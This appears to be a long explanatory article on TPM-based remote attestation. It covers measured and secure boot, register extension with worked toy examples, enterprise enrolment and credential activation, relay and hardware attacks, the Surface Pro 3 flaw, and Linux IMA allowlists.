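# Remote attestation of computers: how trusted hardware limits what software can run, and where it fails

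## How a computer proves what software it started

Remote attestation lets a computer prove facts about its hardware and software to a distant party, most often which programs it loaded when it started. A security component inside the machine keeps a record of those programs and signs it with a key that the rest of the machine cannot read. The distant party checks the signature, compares the record with the software it expects, and decides how to treat the machine. Companies use remote attestation to keep tampered laptops off their networks, game publishers use it against cheats, and cloud providers offer it to customers who want to know what runs on a rented server. On PCs the security component is usually a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, writes its specification. The first version used in real machines dates from 2003, and Windows 11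 requires version 2.0.

### Why a service cannot simply ask

Suppose a bank's server should deal only with machines that run one approved operating system. It can't rely on asking each machine for its version number, because the answer comes from software, and a tampered system can send exactly the text that a clean one would. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a December 2024 guide to checking routers and firewalls. An endpoint is a computer or phone that asks to use a network or service. Malicious software on an endpoint can do damage and also keep the endpoint from reporting it.

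A password is weak evidence of what software a computer started, because any program that has read the password can send it. A key file on the disk and a serial number have the same weakness. Many devices identify themselves by a number in flash memory, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), and a user or an intruder can change or copy that number. If the copy is exact, the owner may be unable to tell the installed device from an impostor.

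A proof therefore needs a secret that isn't copied when the computer's files are, a record of the software that later software cannot rewrite, and a firm link between the two. The proof is of little use if a compromised machine can present another machine's identity and clean record.

### The TPM and its keys

A TPM keeps keys and boot records apart from the computer's main software. It can be a separate chip on the motherboard, firmware that runs in an isolated part of the main processor, or a virtual device that a cloud host supplies to a virtual machine. The operating system uses it through a fixed set of commands. The operating system can request a signature this way, but no command returns the private half of a signing key that the TPM made for its own use.

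Another component has to supply the values the TPM stores, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, because the TPM does not monitor the computer itself. Most of the difficulty in attestation comes from this dependence. If the code that made a record was bad, the record can be false even though the TPM protects it very well.

Attestation with a TPM uses two keys. The endorsement key identifies one TPM, and its manufacturer usually issues a certificate for the key so that outsiders can tell a genuine TPM from software that imitates one. The attestation key signs statements about the machine's state. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting malicious firmware, describes a remote party encrypting a secret with the public half of the endorsement key, so that only the TPM holding the private half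 can recover it. In the usual method, the encrypted package also names an attestation key, and the TPM releases the secret only if it holds that key too. Returning the secret therefore shows that both keys are in the same TPM.

The TPM signs reports about the machine with a separate attestation key because a key that proves identity has to sign whatever random challenge a server sends. If one key did both, malicious software could write a false report, present it to the TPM as a challenge, and get a valid signature on it. The attestation key is restricted to prevent this. Every structure that the TPM builds itself begins with a fixed four-byte tag (the byte FF, then the character codes for "TCG"), and the TPM will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that begins with that tag.

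Makers of network equipment can simplify the process by shipping each router with two certificates already installed, one for an identity key and one for an attestation key, both containing the same serial number. Identifying a router raises no privacy concern, but a permanent key on a personal computer would let every service recognise the machine. An intermediary can therefore certify the computer's attestation key without revealing which TPM it belongs to.

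Attestation depends on signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could forge the kinds that TPMs have used so far. Version 185 of the TPM specification, from March 2026, adds replacements. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) names ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys, both standardised by the US agency NIST. The change will be slow because more than a billion devices already contain the group's technologies.

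### Refusing code and recording code

A PC starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard, which follows the UEFI standard on current machines, sets up the hardware and loads a small program called the boot loader. The boot loader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. Each stage controls the machine until it hands over to the next, so it can inspect the next stage before running it.

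Under secure boot, a stage checks the digital signature on the next piece of code and halts if the check fails. Under measured boot, a stage hashes the next piece of code, sends the hash to the TPM, and then starts the code whatever the hash is. The hash, which engineers call a measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, explain that one failed signature check stops the whole start-up under secure boot, while measured boot builds a list of measurements and enforces nothing.

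Measured boot alone, then, doesn't stop malware from running; it only records the malware accurately. But the record can expose software that a signature check accepts. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues describe how BlackLotus, malware that loads before the operating system, got past Secure Boot by using a boot loader that was validly signed but vulnerable. The signature showed only that an accepted party had once approved the loader. A measurement identifies the exact loader, so a remote party that knows the vulnerable version's hash can reject the machine.

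Many PCs use both methods. Owners often disable or misconfigure Secure Boot, and a remote party can detect this because the measured record includes the Secure Boot settings.

Neither method can check the first code that runs, because nothing runs before it. This code is called the root of trust for measurement. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines a root of trust as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Manufacturers put the code in read-only memory or protected flash, but the TPM cannot verify it. If an attacker replaces it, the new code can report the hash of good firmware while loading bad firmware, and no later measurement can be trusted.

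### A register that cannot go back

The TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of them, and each has room for one hash value. A single register may have to account for dozens or even thousands of measurements, so it cannot hold a list. It holds a running digest instead. Software cannot write a value into the register directly. It can only extend the register with a new measurement, and the TPM then computes:

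`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. The result replaces the old value.

Replacing H with a toy rule makes the behaviour easy to check by hand. The new register value is the remainder when (7 × old value + measurement) is divided by 101. The register starts at 0, the boot loader's measurement is 3, and the kernel's is 5.

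- Measuring 3 and then 5: the register goes to 7 × 0 + 3 = 3, and then to 7 × 3 + 5 = 26.
- Measuring 5 and then 3: the register goes to 7 × 0 + 5 = 5, and then to 7 × 5 + 3 = 38.

The same two programs give a different result in the opposite order, because the second step acts on the result of the first. The real rule also depends on order, which is useful because code that runs early can interfere with everything that runs after it.

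The toy rule is not secure, though. Suppose the machine loads an infected kernel with measurement 9 instead of 5. The register goes to 7 × 3 + 9 = 30. The infected kernel is now running, and it can extend the register again with any number its author chooses. To get back to the clean value, 26, the author needs a number x such that 7 × 30 + x leaves remainder 26. Since 210 leaves remainder 8, x is 18, and extending the register with 18 removes the evidence that the infected kernel was loaded.

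With SHA-256, the author has no practical way to solve the same equation, H(PCR_old || x) = clean value. There are 2^256 possible outputs, and no known method is usefully better than guessing. There is also no command to remove a measurement, so once the hash of an infected kernel is in the register, every later value depends on it.

Only a reset returns the boot registers to their starting value. (A TPM also has a few registers that software may reset, for other purposes.) Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that the hardware provide no way to reset the boot registers without running the trusted first code again. Otherwise, an attacker could start infected software, clear the registers, and then extend them in the right order with the hashes of clean software, which are not secret.

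The TPM has several registers so that a change in one kind of software doesn't affect the values for the others. For example, a new add-in card changes register 2 but not register 0. By convention, most registers come in pairs, with code in the even one and configuration in the odd one.

| Register | What it records on a typical PC |
| --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | Motherboard firmware, and its settings |
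| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in cards, and their settings |
| 4 and 5 | The boot loader that the firmware starts, and its configuration |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure boot policy: the keys and settings for checking the boot loader |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements that the boot loader makes |
| 10 | Measurements that the operating system makes |

### One exchange from start to finish

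The registers are useful to a distant party checking the computer, called the verifier, only if it can read them without trusting the software in between. Suppose the verifier accepts only the loader with measurement 3 and the kernel with measurement 5, under the toy rule. An exchange then goes like this.

1. The verifier generates a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine along with a list of the registers it wants to see.
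2. Software on the machine passes the nonce to the TPM. The TPM reads the registers, packs their contents together with the nonce, and signs the package with the attestation key. The signed package is called a quote. Here it covers the value 26.
3. The machine fetches its event log, an ordinary file in which each boot stage wrote down what it measured: loader, 3; kernel, 5. It sends the quote and the log to the verifier.
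4. The verifier checks the signature, and checks that the attestation key belongs to the machine it meant to question.
5. It compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent. A quote that someone saved last week, before an infection, contains a different number. The verifier also rejects an answer that took too long.
6. It replays the log. Starting from 0, it applies the extend rule to each entry in turn and compares the result with the signed register value. The entries 3 and 5 give 26, which matches.
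7. It compares the log entries with the expected values, which normally come from the software's maker in a signed list.
8. It applies its policy and reports the result to the service, which admits the machine, limits it or refuses it.

If the machine loads the infected kernel, whose measurement is 9, the register holds 30. If the malware edits the log so that it still lists 3 and 5, the replay gives 26, which does not match the signed 30, and the exchange fails at step 6. If the malware leaves the log alone, the replay gives 30 and matches, but 9 is not on the list of expected values, so the exchange fails at step 7. If the malware edits the quote, the signature is no longer valid.

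So the log does not need its own signature, and the exchange does not need an encrypted connection to be trustworthy. Encryption is still sensible, because an attacker could use the list of software versions to choose which known flaws to try.

The early stages of start-up run once and in a fixed order, so a software maker can publish a single correct register value and the verifier can skip the log. Once an operating system is running, programs start in a different order each time, so there may never be one correct value, and the verifier has to check each log entry.

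The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier sent the challenge, but not that the measurements are recent. A server that has been running since it started in March will return its March measurements in June, under a fresh signature. Birkholz and colleagues make the general point that a verifier using a nonce cannot tell how much time passed between when a claim was made and when it was collected. The machine's state may also change right after it answers.

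The check also depends on the list of expected values, which the cryptography cannot show to be correct. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insiders could tamper with software before its maker computes and signs the list, which would make the tampered version the expected one. They also advise against the older TPM 1.2, which offers only the SHA-1 hash function. Researchers can build two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and the exchange cannot detect a swap between them. Even a perfect match shows only that a known package is running unmodified, and the owner still has to decide whether it is the right package for the job.

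### The roles in RFC 9334

The common vocabulary for these exchanges comes from RFC 9334, published in January 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most of the internet's technical standards. The document is informational, though people often mistake it for a standard. Birkholz and colleagues define roles in it rather than machines, so one machine can fill several roles.

The attester is the machine under examination, and it sends evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result, which the relying party uses to make a decision, such as whether to let the machine onto a network. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier that the hardware can measure and sign properly, for example in the certificate for an endorsement key. A reference value provider gives the verifier the expected measurements. The verifier and the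 relying party each have an owner, typically an administrator, who sets the policy.

The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model lets the attester keep a result and use it with several services, but the result becomes less current over time. The background-check model can expose details of the machine's software to every service that requests a check.

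When the verifier is separate from the relying party, each makes a different judgement. The verifier can establish that a laptop is genuine and runs approved software. The relying party decides whether to accept it. A company, for example, may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of that model, so it also needs a list of the machines it has enrolled. RFC 9334 describes trust as "a choice one makes about another system", and the relying party uses the verifier's findings to inform that choice.

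### Reporting is not enforcing

The exchange does not stop any program from running. A machine infected with malware can return a valid quote, fail the comparison, and keep running the malware. Attestation restricts code only if something acts on the result, which can happen in two places.

One way to limit what software runs is to have the machine itself block it. Secure boot halts on a bad signature, and an operating system can block programs that are not on an approved list. These checks work without a network and stop code before it runs. However, they depend on the code that performs them being intact, and someone with enough control over the machine can often switch them off.

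In the design Birkholz and colleagues describe, the service, or relying party, treats the attester as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its policy. An attacker therefore gains nothing by blocking the exchange or deleting the evidence. Their examples include a bank that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state, a health system that withholds patient records from such a machine, and a manufacturer that sends the decryption key for a machine learning model only to a device whose protected environment passes the check.

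The pressure a service can apply by withholding access depends on how much the machine's owner needs that access. A router is useless if it cannot join the network, but a PC shut out of one company's network can still run any program its owner likes.

Some designs enforce the check on the machine itself. A TPM can store a disk encryption key and release it only while chosen registers hold chosen values, so an altered boot loader cannot decrypt the disk. RFC 9334 also describes a watchdog timer to counter malware that blocks reboots to keep security updates out. The timer runs in a protected part of the device and forces a restart if it stops receiving regular, fresh attestation results.

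### Three attackers

How far a quote can be trusted depends on how much of the machine an attacker controls.

The weakest attacker can only run a program with a normal user's rights, perhaps from an email attachment. The program can read the user's files, copy passwords and key files to another machine, and send any claim over the network. It cannot change what the firmware loads or copy the attestation key. Attestation therefore works well against the use of stolen files on another machine, which lacks that key. It is less effective when the malicious program sends its requests from the original machine, because a quote describes the machine, and the machine's boot record is still in good order.

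A stronger attacker controls the operating system, and with it every message between the TPM and the network. This attacker can edit the log, suppress evidence, extend the registers and request genuine quotes, but cannot forge the TPM's signature or return a register to an earlier value. The attacker can still deceive the verifier in two ways. If the attacker took over after a clean start, the boot measurements are still clean. The attacker can also pass the verifier's nonce to a healthy machine and send back that machine's quote, which is called a relay attack. Fedorkow and colleagues counter the relay with the paired certificates described earlier. The certificates for the key that secures the connection and the key that signs the quote must carry the same serial number and be signed by the same manufacturer. A verifier that does not check the pairing will accept the other machine's quote.

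An attacker at this level may also reach the firmware, which is worse for the owner. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues note that malicious firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk, because it is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard. If the attacker altered the stored firmware and the first trusted code is intact, the measurements will show the change. But if the malicious code exploits a flaw in genuine firmware that is already running, the firmware's hash remains correct.

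The strongest attacker has physical access to the hardware, and may be a thief, a data-centre technician or, quite often, the machine's lawful owner. They can open the case, listen on the wires between the chips, disturb the power supply or the clock at a chosen moment, or cut into the chip package. They can also move the TPM to another device. Fedorkow and colleagues concede that a counterfeit device containing a stolen TPM may be indistinguishable from the real one, and they advise owners to protect the equipment physically. Defences vary widely with price. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range from a Bluetooth speaker, where the only real isolation might be "the sturdy housing of the device", to specialised chips with countermeasures against these attacks.

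A verifier can account for who physically holds a machine by accepting machines on its own premises and distrusting identical ones elsewhere. This works when the owner of the machine and the owner of the service want the same thing. But when a service uses attestation to control what people do with their own computers, the people being checked have the hardware and as much time as they like to attack it. Anyone who extracts the attestation key from the TPM no longer needs the approved software or even the machine. They can sign any register values with any nonce, and the quote will pass every check in the exchange.

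## Company fleets: admitting only known machines in a known state

Remote attestation works best when one organisation owns the machines, runs the verifier and writes the list of expected values, as a company can when it issues laptops to its staff or runs its own servers. The company chooses the firmware and kernels its machines run, so it can know the right measurements in advance. It can also record which TPM is in which machine before anyone else touches it, which a bank cannot do with its customers' computers. Most of the people who use the machines also have no wish to defeat the check.

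Even so, companies seldom use hardware attestation to control access. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck reviewed 110 publications from 2020 to 2025 with "zero trust" networks in mind. These networks check both the user and the device on every request to an internal service, wherever the request comes from. The review found that checks on users have matured, with passkeys for example, but checks on devices still tend to rely on software reporting about itself, which a compromised operating system can falsify. Uptake is probably slow in part because hardware attestation takes so much work.

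### Enrolment

A company enrols a machine by reading the public half of its endorsement key and recording it, usually as a SHA-256 hash, in an asset record with the machine's serial number and department.

The manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key cannot replace that record, because it shows only that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Keylime's *Attestation Security* notes that the certificate contains nothing about the device around the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group left that information out on purpose. A verifier that accepts every certified TPM will therefore accept an attacker's newly bought laptop as well as the company's.

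Products support both policies. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* documents a service that issues identities to servers. Its administrators can name the manufacturers they trust, list the hashes of particular keys, or do both. If they do both, a TPM needs to satisfy only one of the two settings, so adding a trusted manufacturer to a configuration that already lists hashes loosens the check. According to Microsoft's *Key Attestation*, Windows certificate servers offer the same two methods and a third, in which the server accepts the client's claim that the key came from a TPM without verifying it.

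Keylime, an open-source attestation system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, leaves its users to confirm each machine's identity. A client program on each machine registers the machine's keys under an identifier that the program generates at random or the user supplies. By default, Keylime does not check which machine the identifier belongs to, and the client program could give a false one. An administrator can check the endorsement key by hand, or consult an inventory of hostnames and keys before adding a machine to the verifier. Some machines also carry a manufacturer's certificate that includes the serial number.

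If malware is already running on a machine when the company reads its key for the inventory, the malware can supply a different key, and the company will enrol the attacker's TPM. It is safer to read keys before a machine goes into use, or to get them from the maker by a separate route.

### Credential activation

The enrolled key usually can't sign quotes. Every TPM 2.0 must have an endorsement key that only decrypts, as *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only* explains, and only some also have one that signs. The company therefore must check that the attestation key, which will sign the quotes, is in the same TPM as the enrolled key. Google's *Credential Activation* describes the exchange that does this. The steps below add the cryptography that TPM 2.0 uses.

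1. The TPM generates an attestation key. The machine sends the server the public halves of both keys and a description of the attestation key's properties.
2. The server looks up the endorsement key in its list. It also checks that the attestation key can sign only the TPM's own statements and can never leave the TPM.
3. The server computes the attestation key's "name", a hash of its public half and its properties. It then picks a random seed and a random secret, encrypts the seed with the endorsement key, and encrypts the secret with a key K that it derives from the seed and the name: `K = KDF(seed, name)`. KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into an encryption key.
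4. The machine hands both encrypted items to its TPM and points to the two keys. The TPM decrypts the seed, works out the name of the attestation key it actually holds, and derives K for itself. If the name is the one the server used, the TPM can decrypt the secret and return it.
5. The machine sends the secret back. The server now accepts the attestation key for that asset, and often issues a certificate for it.

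An impostor that copies another machine's endorsement certificate, which is public, fails at step 4 because it cannot decrypt the seed. Malware on a properly enrolled machine might try to use an attestation key made in ordinary software, which would let it sign false quotes. If it imports that key into the TPM, the key's properties record that the key is not confined to the TPM, and the server rejects it at step 2. If the malware reports false properties, the server computes a different name for the key, and the TPM will not release the secret.

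SPIRL gives a machine five minutes to answer and deletes the session after a correct answer, so nobody can reuse it. The exchange checks only keys, so an infected machine can complete it. The infection should show up later, when the TPM signs the registers.

### From verdict to restriction

Wisehart (2026) objects in *Remote Attestation* that a server in an ordinary fleet stays trusted after installation, whatever happens to it. In his design, each server has a node identity key in addition to its endorsement and attestation keys. The node identity key can sign anything, so the server can use it for ordinary network connections, but the TPM allows its use only while the registers hold approved values.

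Every connection inside the fleet uses mutual TLS, which encrypts traffic and requires both ends to present a certificate. The company's registration authority, which approves certificate requests, rejects any server that has not sent correct measurements. Other servers then refuse connections from it. For laptops, the company can make this decision one step earlier, when the laptop tries to join the network. *What Attestation is* lists permission to join the network among the things a successful check can unlock, along with storage and login credentials.

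A certificate shows only that a server passed the check when the certificate was issued, so its lifetime matters. If it is valid for a year, a server that passed in January can restart with a bad kernel in February and keep using the certificate until the company revokes it and every other server has received the revocation. If it is valid for a day, the server has to pass again each day, but a verifier outage of more than a day would shut out the whole fleet.

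A company can also restrict a machine without any server by sealing a secret, such as the disk key, which ties it to chosen register values. In the toy example from the previous section, a disk key sealed to 26, the value for the approved loader and kernel, stays locked if malware swaps the kernel and changes the register value to 30. Wisehart suggests sealing all or part of the main file system, since it holds the server's data and credentials. It makes sense to use both sealing and a registration authority, because a sealed secret stays available to a kernel that the company has since found to be unsafe, whereas the authority can stop issuing certificates the same day.

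Keylime (2026) delivers secrets to a new machine in a related way. The administrator encrypts a package of passwords or keys and sends it to the machine with one share of the decryption key. The verifier holds the other share and sends it only after the machine has passed its checks. The verifier then keeps requesting fresh quotes. If a machine fails, the verifier sends a signed notice to the other machines in the fleet rather than to the failed machine, which might not act on it if compromised. For example, if server A normally logs in to server B, B can delete A's key from the list of keys it accepts.

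### Updates change the expected values

Most of the labour comes from ordinary maintenance. Suppose the company replaces the toy kernel, measurement 5, with a security update whose measurement is 6. The loader still brings the register to 3, but the new kernel brings it to 7 × 3 + 6 = 27. A TPM that sealed a secret to 26 will refuse to release it at 27, just as it did at 30, because it checks only whether the value matches, and a patch changes the value just as an infection does.

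The usual solution is to seal the secret to a public key instead of a fixed value. Whoever holds the private key can then sign 27 as an approved value before the update goes out, and the TPM will accept it. Wisehart notes that the signing key can be kept on each server, which must then evaluate updates itself, or with a central authority. Central signing looks safer, since an intruder who controls a server could misuse a key stored there. Either way, the signature on 26 doesn't expire by itself, so the server can still go back to the old kernel, with its flaws, unless the policy also includes a version counter.

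The verifier has the same problem on a larger scale. The Keylime project considers fixed register values fragile because any update to the firmware, the boot loaders, the kernel or the small file system that the kernel starts from changes them. Suppose one register records two boot loaders and a kernel in turn, and the company accepts three versions of each. The register then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acceptable final values, but only nine different log entries are acceptable. The project therefore prefers to check the entries in the event log against a policy.

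Someone still has to supply the nine hashes and decide when to drop the old ones. A laptop that has spent six months in a drawer will start with six-month-old software. If the company still accepts that software, an attacker can boot it to exploit its known flaws, but if the company rejects it, the laptop's user can't work until someone helps. Wisehart describes measuring every step of the boot process for every machine as "a tremendous undertaking", because it affects how the company builds and distributes its firmware and kernels. He does see a benefit in being forced to clean up old systems and examine the supply chain.

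A company can withdraw trust from a vulnerable boot loader more easily than the makers of Secure Boot can. It only has to update its own machines before removing the loader from its list, whereas they risk preventing machines all over the world from starting. But the company's list must be right, because a mistake can make healthy machines fail attestation. In Keylime, deliberately causing such a failure counts as a successful attack, because other systems act on the results and the failures can spread.

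### Repeating the check

Wisehart's guarantee applies to the moment of start-up, and he leaves later attacks to other security software. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, try to extend attestation to the whole time a machine runs. The document is a May 2026 public review draft by the American non-profit MITRE and two companies. It covers software inside trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor that isolate code from the operating system. It doesn't cover ordinary TPM fleets, but its rules for combining and acting on verdicts would make sense in a company fleet too.

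The draft divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, and the image layer covers the software loaded on top. The runtime layer covers whether the kernel's internal tables have since changed, which programs have started, and where they connect. By default, the machine collects runtime evidence every 60 seconds.

A failure in any layer means an overall failure, and the machine loses its access. Unusual behaviour by an application can instead produce an alert, and the machine keeps its access while administrators check whether their expectations were wrong. This seems necessary in practice, because a list of normal behaviour is much harder to get right than a list of kernel hashes. The draft also lets a company restrict new and renewed credentials to machines that currently pass. Since a credential may still be valid after a machine stops passing,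 the company's systems can also block traffic or cut off access to encryption keys as soon as they receive a failure verdict.

Frequent reports give an attacker more old reports to replay. Each report therefore carries a higher number than the one before, and the receiver rejects any report whose number is no higher than that of the last one it accepted.

The rule on expected values helps against insiders. The platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and the monitoring programs, and customers cannot override them, so someone with a customer's stolen administrator credentials can't approve a modified kernel.

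The hardest part of Spina and colleagues' design to carry over to a company laptop is where it checks the evidence. Checking a kernel can require reading gigabytes of memory, so they put the program that compares evidence with expectations inside the protected environment or next to it, and send out only signed results. They can do this because the processor isolates that environment. On an ordinary laptop, the program would depend on the kernel it checks. They acknowledge in their draft that, even in the intended setting, their basic kernel checks miss some ways of redirecting kernel functions, and that malware that stays within normal behaviour will raise no alarm.

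### The cuckoo attack

All of this assumes that the quote came from the machine being checked. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) shows how that assumption can fail. In its example, Alice uses a trusted phone to check whether her PC is clean. Malware on the PC forwards the phone's challenge to an attacker's computer that contains a genuine TPM. That computer has started approved software, so it returns a fresh, correctly signed quote that describes a healthy machine. Alice concludes that her PC is healthy and types her password into it. Parno named this relay the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

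Credential activation doesn't prevent it, because both keys in the exchange are in the same TPM, even though that TPM is in the wrong computer.

Parno used predicate logic to find the mistaken assumption. Simplified, his rules are:

- If Alice vouches for the physical security of a computer, it is physically secure.
- A TPM can be trusted if it is in a physically secure computer, and cannot be trusted if it is in an insecure one.
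- A computer can be trusted if and only if its TPM can.
- If a computer reports that a certain TPM is inside it, that TPM is inside it.

Alice vouches for the physical security of her PC. The malware reports that the attacker's TPM is inside the PC. By the last rule, the TPM is therefore in the PC, and the other rules then imply that both can be trusted. But the same TPM is in the attacker's computer, which is not physically secure, so the rules also imply that neither can be trusted. The contradiction comes from the last rule, which treats a claim by the machine under examination as true.

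Unplugging the network cable does not remove the contradiction, because none of the rules involves a network. An attacker with physical possession of a TPM can extract its private key and give a copy to the malware, which can then imitate the TPM without a connection. Timing the answer would not have worked either. TPMs of that period took half a second or more to identify themselves, and the time varied a lot. Parno calculated that light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature, so the delay from a relay would have been hard to distinguish from the normal variation.

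Parno proposed replacing the last rule with one that relies on a trusted person: if she says that a certain TPM is in a certain computer, then it is. This was awkward for someone like Alice, who has no easy way to find out which TPM is in her PC. Of the options he thought deployable, Parno favoured printing a hash of the TPM's key on the case, but he found none of the options fully satisfying.

A company's enrolment list serves as that trusted person's statement for thousands of machines at once. Suppose malware on an enrolled laptop relays the company's challenge to the attacker's TPM. If the malware presents that TPM's endorsement key, the server won't find it on the list. If it presents the laptop's key, the attacker's TPM can't decrypt the seed. The laptop's own TPM can decrypt it, but will then sign registers that show any malware loaded during start-up. A service that deals with strangers'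 computers has no such list, so relays are a much harder problem for it.

### Stolen and borrowed machines

The list of known machines doesn't stop an attacker who has one of them. A stolen laptop that starts normally returns a genuine quote showing a healthy state. The company has to remove the laptop's key from the list, and until somebody reports the theft, the user's password or passkey has to keep the thief out.

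A thief with some skill can also interfere with the measurements. Parno stressed that the TPM's specification offers no guarantees once an adversary has physical possession of the TPM. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* demonstrates such an attack with a small device that sits on the wires between a computer and a separate TPM chip and alters the traffic to put false measurements in the registers. A thief with this kind of access can run other software on a machine that still appears to run the company's.

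An attacker can also use a clean machine to answer for an infected one. Suppose laptop A is infected and the attacker can use laptop B, which is clean and enrolled, perhaps through an accomplice on the staff. A forwards its challenges to B and returns B's answers. A verifier that checks only whether the key is somewhere on the list will record A as healthy. If the verifier compares the key with the entry for A, it will reject the answer, so A has to identify itself as B and gets only the access that B has. If the key for network connections is also confined to B's TPM, A needs B's help for every new connection, and the company can cut A off by removing B from the list.

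### The Surface Pro 3 flaw

The earlier cases involved either a quote from the wrong machine or tampered hardware. In 2021 Google researchers found that Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet could return a false record with its TPM and wiring untouched. Microsoft (2021) published the flaw on 18 October as CVE-2021-42299, and the researchers called it "TPM Carte Blanche".

A TPM can keep separate sets of registers for different hash functions, and firmware has to record each measurement in every set that is switched on. The tablet had one set for SHA-1 and one for SHA-256. According to Google's *CVE-2021-42299*, the firmware recorded its measurements only in the SHA-1 set, so after start-up the SHA-256 registers reserved for the firmware and boot process still contained zeros.

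Under the toy rule, an infected kernel normally leaves the register at 30, and a real hash function offers no practical way to get back to 26. On the Surface, the register was still at 0. Software could extend it with the good loader's published measurement, 3, which gives 7 × 0 + 3 = 3, and then with the good kernel's, 5, which gives 7 × 3 + 5 = 26, the same value as on an uninfected machine. This didn't require breaking the hash function, because the register contained no bad measurement.

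The TPM then correctly signed these values and a fresh nonce with a genuine key, and a log of a normal Windows start matched the registers. Checking the tablet against an enrolment list would not have revealed the problem either, since the tablet really was the company's. Google wrote a tool that used the flaw to get a health certificate from Microsoft's Device Health Attestation, the service a company's management system uses to check whether a Windows machine started properly.

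BleepingComputer reported that an attacker needed the owner's credentials or physical access to the tablet, and The Hacker News gave the flaw's severity as 5.6 out of 10. BleepingComputer also wrote that Microsoft had patched the flaw. But AusCERT's *Microsoft Surface Pro 3 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021), a bulletin of 20 October that quotes Microsoft's advisory, said that no fix was available and passed on the advice to keep strangers away from the device. The Surface Pro 4 and later models were not affected, though machines from other makers with similar firmware may have been.

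The tablet's SHA-1 registers still held the true record, so a verifier that requested both sets of registers could have detected the difference. A simpler option for a company with a good asset list was to stop accepting quotes from the enrolled keys it knew belonged to a Surface Pro 3.

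## Allowlists on a running machine: what boot measurements leave open

Even an accurate boot record stops at the kernel. An employee can open a downloaded program an hour after a laptop starts correctly without changing any boot register. To control programs as well, a company needs an allowlist (a list of the files or signing keys it accepts) and a part of the operating system that checks each program against it.

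On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures software loaded after boot. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM described its design in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004), and the Linux kernel has included IMA since 2009.

### Recording files and refusing them

IMA has two main modes, which an administrator can use together. Measurement continues measured boot. IMA hashes a file before the kernel runs it, writes the hash in a log and extends it into a PCR, usually register 10, but doesn't block the file. Appraisal continues secure boot. IMA compares the file with a hash or signature stored beside it and refuses access if they don't match. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, explains that measurement needs a TPM and a verifier to be useful, while appraisal needs neither because the kernel itself allows or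 refuses access.

A stored hash protects a file less well than a signature does. If the policy allows changes to the file, the kernel replaces the stored hash when a program finishes writing, so the altered file passes the next check. The machine cannot renew a signature this way, because the private key should be on another computer. An intruder could also edit the disk while the system is off. *The return of EVM* (Edge, 2010) describes a companion module meant to detect such offline changes to files and their stored properties.

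The hashing itself adds little overhead. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested IMA by compiling a Linux kernel from the administrator account, which made IMA measure every file the job read or ran, and found no noticeable slowdown.

### One program from launch to verdict

Using the earlier toy rule for the registers, suppose a laptop runs a payroll program with measurement 11. IMA's first log entry summarises the boot registers, which ties the log to that start-up. In this example, that entry has measurement 4, so register 10 goes from 0 to 4.

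1. The user opens the program. Before the kernel loads the file, IMA finds a policy rule that covers it and hashes its contents.
2. IMA adds the hash and the file's path to the log and extends register 10 to 7 × 4 + 11 = 39.
3. If appraisal is on, IMA also checks the stored signature. The kernel starts the program only if the signature is valid.
4. At the next check, the verifier replays the IMA log against a quote of register 10, gets 39, and looks for the program's hash on the allowlist.
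5. If the hash is there, the service lets the laptop carry on. A tampered copy with measurement 12 would fail here.

*TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) timed a similar exchange on a desktop PC whose log had about 8,000 entries. The first check took 15 seconds on average, including 12.2 seconds to read the log and build a tree of hashes over it. Later checks reused that work and took about 3 seconds, most of which the TPM spent producing the quote. The server rejected a swapped program file, an edited log, a replayed report and a software imitation of a TPM. It also required at least 500 log entries, since a much shorter log suggests that someone started the machine with measurement switched off.

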